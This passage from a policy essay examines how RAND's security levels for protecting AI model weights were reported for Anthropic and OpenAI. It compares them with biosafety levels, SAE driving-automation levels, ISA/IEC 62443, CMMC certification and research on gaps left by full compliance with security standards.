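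The biggest change was in the summary at the top of Mehta's article, which said both companies were "below the required Rand Corporation Level 3 standard". That wording ruled out either company being at level 3. The body of the article described them as "at or below" level 3, dropping the word "just", so the description would also fit a lab at level 1.

RAND's report doesn't tell anyone which level to reach, so it gives no basis for the word "required". The word may have come from the experts in the story, since Neuberger wanted the government to require more and Rosen spoke of what a company would need against China. But Rosen said level 3 was well below that, so a company could meet Mehta's supposed requirement and still be vulnerable to the Chinese hackers in her headline.

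These are ordinary mistakes in short news articles, and the writers had only another newspaper's account of unpublished assessments. RAND's disclaimer about compliance is in its report, but it is left out when people quote only the number. Publishing a one-sentence finding that includes the attacker and the date would make such mistakes less likely.

### A warning and a failing grade

The December story gave the public almost the same message that Lahav and Nevo's imagined official would give a lab at level 3. Most readers will never open RAND's report, but they could learn from one sentence that two leading AI companies probably can't stop a determined government from stealing their models. This point is important, and Anthropic's own report supports it.

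Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) gave the same warning in its headline without mentioning a level. The level 3 rating added the more reassuring half of the message, that the companies' defenses may be good enough against criminals. It also let experts say how far the companies had to go, as Rosen did.

The rating was much weaker as a grade because readers had no published method to examine and couldn't tell which company had done better or what either had failed to do. Mitch and colleagues list public disclosure of noncompliance among the penalties in their strictest system. Before that, developers would know the requirements and submit a security plan, and officials would review the plan and inspect the company. Anthropic and OpenAI received the bad publicity without any of those steps. The two people who spoke to the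 newspaper may have thought the public needed to know anyway, and they had a good case on the danger from states.

A failing grade may also lead companies to make the wrong improvements. For a company embarrassed to be "below level 3", the easiest response is to complete whatever is missing from the SL3 list and announce the result. That would improve its protection against criminals and insiders. But the measures Rosen named for better security were isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access to sensitive information, and she acknowledged that they could slow the development of AI models. She also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies.

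Anthropic could answer the rating by giving RAND or another assessor the access it says was missing and letting them publish a short finding. If outsiders did underrate its security, the finding would help its case. OpenAI could do the same, and readers would then learn which company, if either, had been at level 3.

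## Older graded schemes: biosafety, driving automation, industrial control and defense contracting

Mehta's article called RAND's level 3 "required", probably by accident. Regulators, funders and buyers have deliberately made levels in some older graded schemes mandatory, so those schemes are a useful test of whether levels offered as guidance stay voluntary.

### Biosafety: an advisory manual and the inspector's checklist

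American laboratories that handle dangerous microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features, and the protections increase with the risk. The levels come from a manual that two government health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), have published since 1984. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* says in its foreword that it "is not intended to be a regulatory document", though it accepts that some people may treat it as one. It advises each lab to start with a risk assessment of its own experiments, because no single document can cover every combination of risks.

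Federal law mostly treats the biosafety manual as advice. The government keeps a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that pose a serious threat to health. The biosafety rule for them, eCFR's *§ 73.12 Biosafety*, requires procedures "sufficient to contain" the agent. A lab "should consider" the manual when it writes its safety plan. Under that wording, a lab could consider one of the manual's recommendations, reject it for a good reason and still comply.

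Inspectors apply the manual more firmly. They use standardized checklists based partly on it, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for Inspection*. The program's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-3 Laboratories* cites the manual's sixth edition in its heading. Every row repeats the rule about sufficient containment and names one feature, such as two consecutive self-closing doors or a hands-free sink, with boxes for "No", "Yes" and "N/A". The legal duty is still to provide sufficient containment, but the inspector records whether the lab has each feature. A comments column leaves some room to explain an exception.

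The practice is older than the current edition, since an archived page of the Federal Select Agent Program's *Checklists* described them as "derived from" the fifth edition. It also makes inspection faster, because an inspector can see in a minute whether a door closes by itself but would need much longer to judge whether a whole building could contain a virus.

Some local governments went further. Boxborough, Massachusetts, requires labs that use certain biological agents to work "only in strict conformity with the most recent edition" of the manual, so each revision of the manual also changes the town's rules. The Boxborough Board of Health's *Biological Safety Regulations* ban work that needs BSL-3, and a violation can cost $500 a day. The lab's own biosafety committee decides which level an agent needs, so a company that wants to stay in town has a reason to prefer BSL-2. Perhaps for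 that reason, the committee must include a representative of the health board and a local resident.

Boston requires a permit for any lab at BSL-3 or above, according to the Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Safety*. Boston University's *Boston Public Health Commission Requirements* adds that labs must follow the manual's highest safety standards. The city acted after three Boston University researchers infected themselves with tularemia, a bacterial disease. The university waited until six months after the first two infections to tell the city. The Scientist's *Boston to regulate research* reported that opposition to a planned high-security lab grew when people learned of the infections in January 2005. A lawyer for a group opposing the lab said there was no comprehensive federal or state program regulating such labs. The city relied on the manual, which was already respected,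 instead of writing its own technical standards.

NIH, meanwhile, already makes compliance with its guidelines on genetic research a condition of funding, according to a table of changes that NIH (2026) published in August with a draft policy. The policy would replace those guidelines and cover far more kinds of research. The draft, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), names the biosafety manual as the "primary handbook" for risk assessments. The policy would apply to every relevant study at an institution that receives NIH money, including studies that someone else pays for, and NIH could end an institution's funding for breaking it. Some duties would also depend directly on the biosafety level. An institution would have to report any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4 to NIH, including potential exposures, but could handle most minor incidents at lower levels itself. Comments closed on October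 19. As of June, NIH planned to publish the final policy in the fall.

The National Academies' *Workshop Discussion* describes a meeting where one speaker argued that nobody should consider the manual regulatory, because CDC and NIH have no regulatory authority. Paul Meechan, one of the manual's editors, noted that institutions and agencies had used its general recommendations to write more prescriptive guidance, and he saw no problem with that. The first argument offers little reassurance to anyone who wants guidance to stay voluntary. RAND has no regulatory authority either, but a city council or federal agency that does could adopt RAND's lists at any time.

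### Driving automation: levels that the manufacturer assigns

SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the J3016 standard in 2014. It defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, based on how a person and a car's automated system divide the driving. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the person must supervise it. At level 3, the system does all the driving while it is on, but the person must take over when prompted. A level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without help, but only drives under certain conditions, such as on particular roads. A level 5 system can drive wherever a typical human driver could.

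One of the guiding principles in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". The standard "imposes no requirements" and says it would be wrong to call a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe" because it doesn't meet the definition of level 4. An earlier summary, SAE International's *Automated Driving*, also called the levels "technical rather than legal".

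But SAE's stated purposes for the levels include "answering questions of scope" for people who write laws and regulations. A law can use a level to specify which cars it covers without using it to specify how safe those cars must be. California did this in 2018, when its rules for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads used levels 3 to 5 to define the vehicles they covered.

Even this limited use created a problem, because SAE lets the manufacturer assign the level. The level reflects what the company designed a feature to do, and SAE says no set of tests could conclusively verify it. When a law uses the level to decide who needs a permit, a company's description of its own product can determine whether it needs one. Tesla told California's motor vehicle department that its "Full Self-Driving" feature was a level 2 system, which put it outside the rules on autonomous vehicles. In 2022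 the department accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving".

In that dispute, the level described the system more accurately than the brand name did. SAE discourages the term "self-driving" altogether, and anyone who knew the scale could see from "level 2" that the driver still had to watch the road. The levels worked well as a vocabulary but less well for deciding which systems a law covered. An AI law would have the same weakness if it required SL4 for certain dangerous models and let each developer decide which of its models were dangerous enough.

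SAE doesn't allow a feature to be called level 2.5 or a "partial" level 4, and it doesn't treat a higher level as better than a lower one. Its rules would exclude labels like "2+" and "just below level 3", which have caused trouble with RAND's scale. SAE can be this strict because its levels describe different divisions of work, and a person either has to be ready to take over or doesn't. RAND's levels describe increasing strength, so being close to a level means something even if nobody can measure how close.

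The two scales also treat failure differently. If the driver of a level 3 car falls asleep and can't take over, the feature is still level 3, because the level reflects the design. A security level also has to reflect the protection actually in place. If a lab aims for level 3, which means stopping criminal gangs, but leaves a copy of its weights on an unprotected server, its protection is well below level 3.

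### Industrial control: target, capability and achieved level

Engineers who secure factories, power plants and waterworks have separate terms for the protection they intend and the protection they have. Their main standards, ISA/IEC 62443, have four security levels, abbreviated SL1 to SL4. Like RAND's levels, these refer to attackers, but the two scales don't match. OT Security Notes' *IEC 62443 SL Mapping* (2026) puts disgruntled employees at SL2, organized crime at SL3 and states at SL4. RAND first deals with insiders at SL3 and has two levels for states. A supplier could therefore sell a lab "SL3" equipment that has little to do with RAND's SL3.

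Each 62443 level comes in three versions, which Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* sets out:

- The target level is how much protection the owner thinks a system needs.
- The capability level is what a product can provide through its own security features, properly configured and without extra safeguards around it.
- The achieved level is what the installed system actually provides.

According to Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, the owner assesses the risk, sets a target level, buys components with suitable capabilities, installs them and checks whether the achieved level meets the target. If it doesn't, the owner can add other safeguards to make up the difference.

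Suppose a water company sets a target level of 3 for the controllers that run its pumps and buys controllers with a capability of 3. The technicians who install them leave one shared password on all the machines, so the achieved level is only 2. The company needs to give each technician a separate account, not buy new controllers. A second site has old controllers with a capability of only 2, but it may still achieve level 3 if the company puts them behind a device that checks every command and locks them in a guarded room.

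The achieved level can also fall later, even if no one changes the equipment. PLCnext, a manufacturer's guide to industrial controllers, gives the example of a company that changes how it manages user accounts and forgets to delete the old accounts. New methods of attack can also lower the level.

For an AI lab with a target of SL4 on RAND's scale and an achieved level of SL3, the three versions would read like this.

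| Version | What the lab would be claiming | Who could support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Target: SL4 | It wants to stop most standard operations by state hackers | The lab's leaders, or a government that set the target |
| Capability: SL4 | Its servers and buildings have the features that SL4 would need, such as hardware limits on outgoing data | Suppliers, and engineers who test the features |
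| Achieved: SL3 | As it runs today, the system will probably stop criminal gangs and insiders, but not states | Someone who has examined the working system |

A lab in this position has a gap but hasn't failed at anything yet, and the middle row shows what kind of gap it is. If the hardware already supports SL4, the remaining work is mostly in settings, staffing and procedures, which the lab might finish within months. If the hardware supports only SL3, the lab may need new chips or a new building, which could take years.

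The distinction also clears up several disputes about AI labs. Google DeepMind's recommended levels are targets, while the chip features in the draft SL5 standard are capabilities. The December ratings of Anthropic and OpenAI were estimates of an achieved level, and by using the word "required", Mehta compared them with a target that no government had set. A company could avoid much of this confusion by saying whether each level it mentions is a target, a capability or an achieved level.

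A 62443 target also applies to a zone, a group of equipment with similar risks, rather than to the whole company. IEC, one of the two bodies behind the standards, describes separate rules for dividing a system into zones and for setting each zone's target. If an AI lab kept its weights in a data center at SL4 and a second full copy on a research server at SL2, a thief would attack the server, so the lab would effectively be at SL2 for theft of the weights.

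This leaves open who decides the achieved level. In Microchip's account, the owner does, so a water company or an AI lab could still overrate its own security. The split narrows what an outside assessor would need to check but doesn't supply the assessor.

ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* makes the owner responsible for setting the target security level after a risk assessment. But *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends that every component aim for at least SL2, because a control system's ability to check the identity of connecting devices is useless if the devices can't identify themselves. Engineers pushed for a common minimum here because one owner's choice affects equipment that has to work with someone else's. AI labs that run their models in other companies' data centers have a similar problem.

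### Defense contracting: from the contractor's word to outside assessment

The US Defense Department presented its cybersecurity certification program for contractors as more than guidance. The proposed rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023), called for a "comprehensive and scalable assessment mechanism" to ensure that contractors had the required protections. The program has three levels, depending on how sensitive the contractor's information is. Most of the requirements come from earlier NIST publications.

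Before CMMC, defense contractors mostly vouched for their own security. The final program rule, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), says the department announced CMMC in 2019 to move away from this "self-attestation" model as threats to its suppliers changed. Under self-attestation, a company that would lose a contract by admitting a gap has an incentive to interpret unclear requirements in its own favor, and the buyer may not find out until someone steals the data.

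When the Department of Defense published the final rule, it explained that companies with only basic contract information, at Level 1, can still assess themselves, as can some at Level 2. But JD Supra's *Ready or Not, CMMC Is Here* gives the department's estimates that 118,290 Level 2 companies, about 95 percent, will need an outside assessment, while 6,760 can assess themselves. Another 3,380 companies will need a Level 3 assessment, which a Defense Department center carries out every three years.

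If an outside assessment cost $100,000, a figure chosen for illustration, one round of assessments at Level 2 would cost almost $12 billion, excluding the cost of fixing any weaknesses. SecurityInfoWatch's *Department of Defense CMMC 2.0 final rule published* includes one author's view that the department had underestimated the cost of assessments and should reimburse companies for the work of meeting the requirements too.

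Cost is a much weaker objection to outside assessment of AI labs. The experts who drafted the European code expected its security duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Even at $10 million each, 15 assessments would cost $150 million, which is small compared with what those companies spend on training models. A shortage of people who can judge defenses against state hackers would be a bigger obstacle.

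Certification also has a lead time of its own. The department announced CMMC in 2019, issued an interim rule in 2020, proposed a revised program in 2023 and made it final in 2024. The rule that puts it into contracts took effect on November 10, 2025, according to the Department of Defense (2025). The process took about six years, even though the program could take most of its requirements from existing documents. At the same pace, an American certification program for AI labs that began now would reach its first contracts in late 2032, though officials could probably move faster because AI has far fewer companies to assess.

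RAND's list for SL3 includes the measures it expected in CMMC's top level. The final version of that level, Level 3, adds 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172 to those of Level 2. The Defense Department describes Level 3 as better protection against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and patient attackers, often state hackers. RAND places the same kind of measures at SL3, which it doesn't expect to stop states. Both descriptions can be right, because a measure can reduce the risk from state hackers without being likely to stop them. But a company with a Level 3 certificate could easily give customers the impression that it can stop them.

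Guidance doesn't need levels to become a legal standard. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework leaves most decisions to each organization, but Ohio's legislature used it in a 2018 law, as Choi (2025) describes in *NIST's Software UnStandards*. The law protects Ohio businesses from liability for a data breach if they put in place suitable controls, such as those in the framework. Because the framework's wording is vague, courts have to work out what following it means.

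### Problems that remain under full compliance

If guidance often becomes a checklist, it matters how much security a completed checklist provides. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined three American standards, for federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid. Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security read the standards line by line, with at least three assigned to each. They assumed that an organization did exactly what the text required and nothing more, and looked for security problems that would remain. They dropped any problem they couldn't all agree on.

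They then asked four compliance experts, two for the tax standard and one for each of the other standards, to judge a selection of the problems. "Confirmed" means the expert had seen the problem or its consequences in practice, and "plausible" means the expert hadn't but thought it could happen elsewhere.

| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
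|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Experts confirmed 36 of the 49 problems they judged: 35 of 40 in the tax and payment card standards, but only one of nine in the grid standard. The grid expert had helped write that family of standards and pointed out that other documents in it cover some of the gaps. The low count could reflect loyalty to the standards or better knowledge of them. The researchers also favored the most serious problems when choosing what to show the experts, so the 73 percent confirmation rate may not apply to all 148 problems.

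The researchers attributed 100 of the 148 problems to missing or ambiguous instructions. The tax standard, for instance, required a review after any "significant change" without defining the term or specifying who should do the review. More exact wording would fix many of these problems, but not the 45 where following the text would leave data exposed. For example, the tax standard let technicians restore a system from backups without checking whether an attacker had tampered with them. It also made people change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write their passwords down.

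Some rules rewarded weaker security. The payment card standard applied extra checks only to companies with certain optional protections, so a company could avoid a bad result by removing the protection. Grid companies could face fines for weaknesses they found and reported themselves. The grid expert also objected to the standard's tiers, which set fewer controls for smaller power producers. Attackers could use public information to find the sites with fewer controls and exploit the missing ones. A published list of AI labs by security level would carry a similar risk, although a capable attacker would probably find the weaker labs without it.

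All four experts had seen auditors use such standards as line-by-line checklists, though NIST insists they shouldn't. Preparing for a three-person audit of one small network took New York City's compliance team and several technicians about four months. A company can also pass an audit shortly before attackers steal its data. Auditors certified the retailer Target under the payment card standard in September 2013, and attackers breached it that November.

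These findings are good evidence that full compliance leaves gaps, but they can't show whether compliance helps. Suppose 30 of every 100 companies would have data stolen in a given year without a standard, and 18 would with it. The standard would prevent 12 thefts, but researchers who looked only for remaining problems would find only the causes of the other 18. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare similar organizations with and without the requirement, ideally by having testers try to break into both.

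Mitch and colleagues compared American compliance systems and linked weak ones to more security gaps, which is some evidence that well-run requirements improve security. The systems came from very different industries, though, so other causes could explain part of the pattern.

Organizations can also do more than a standard requires. New York's experts said that a review board checked every request to install software and that an automatic alarm went off when a new device joined the network. The tax standard required neither measure, but the two dealt with several of the problems that Stevens and colleagues had found. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) studied organizations that add their own measures to fill gaps in mandatory programs. But the grid expert had also audited facilities that did exactly what their standard required and no more. Leading AI labs have the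 money and staff to exceed the minimum, as New York did, though a lab racing its competitors may be tempted not to.

Correcting a standard was also hard. Stevens and colleagues tried nine times over three months to report their findings to the tax agency and got only automated replies. The payment card council, which they reached through one of its members, expanded the next version of its standard to cover a company's whole network, not just the part holding card data.

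RAND can correct a bad item in its lists by publishing a new version. A regulator that had copied the 2024 lists into a rule would also have to amend the rule, and companies would have to follow the mistake until it did. The town of Boxborough avoids that delay by requiring the latest edition of an advisory manual, but this lets the people who write the manual also write the town's law.
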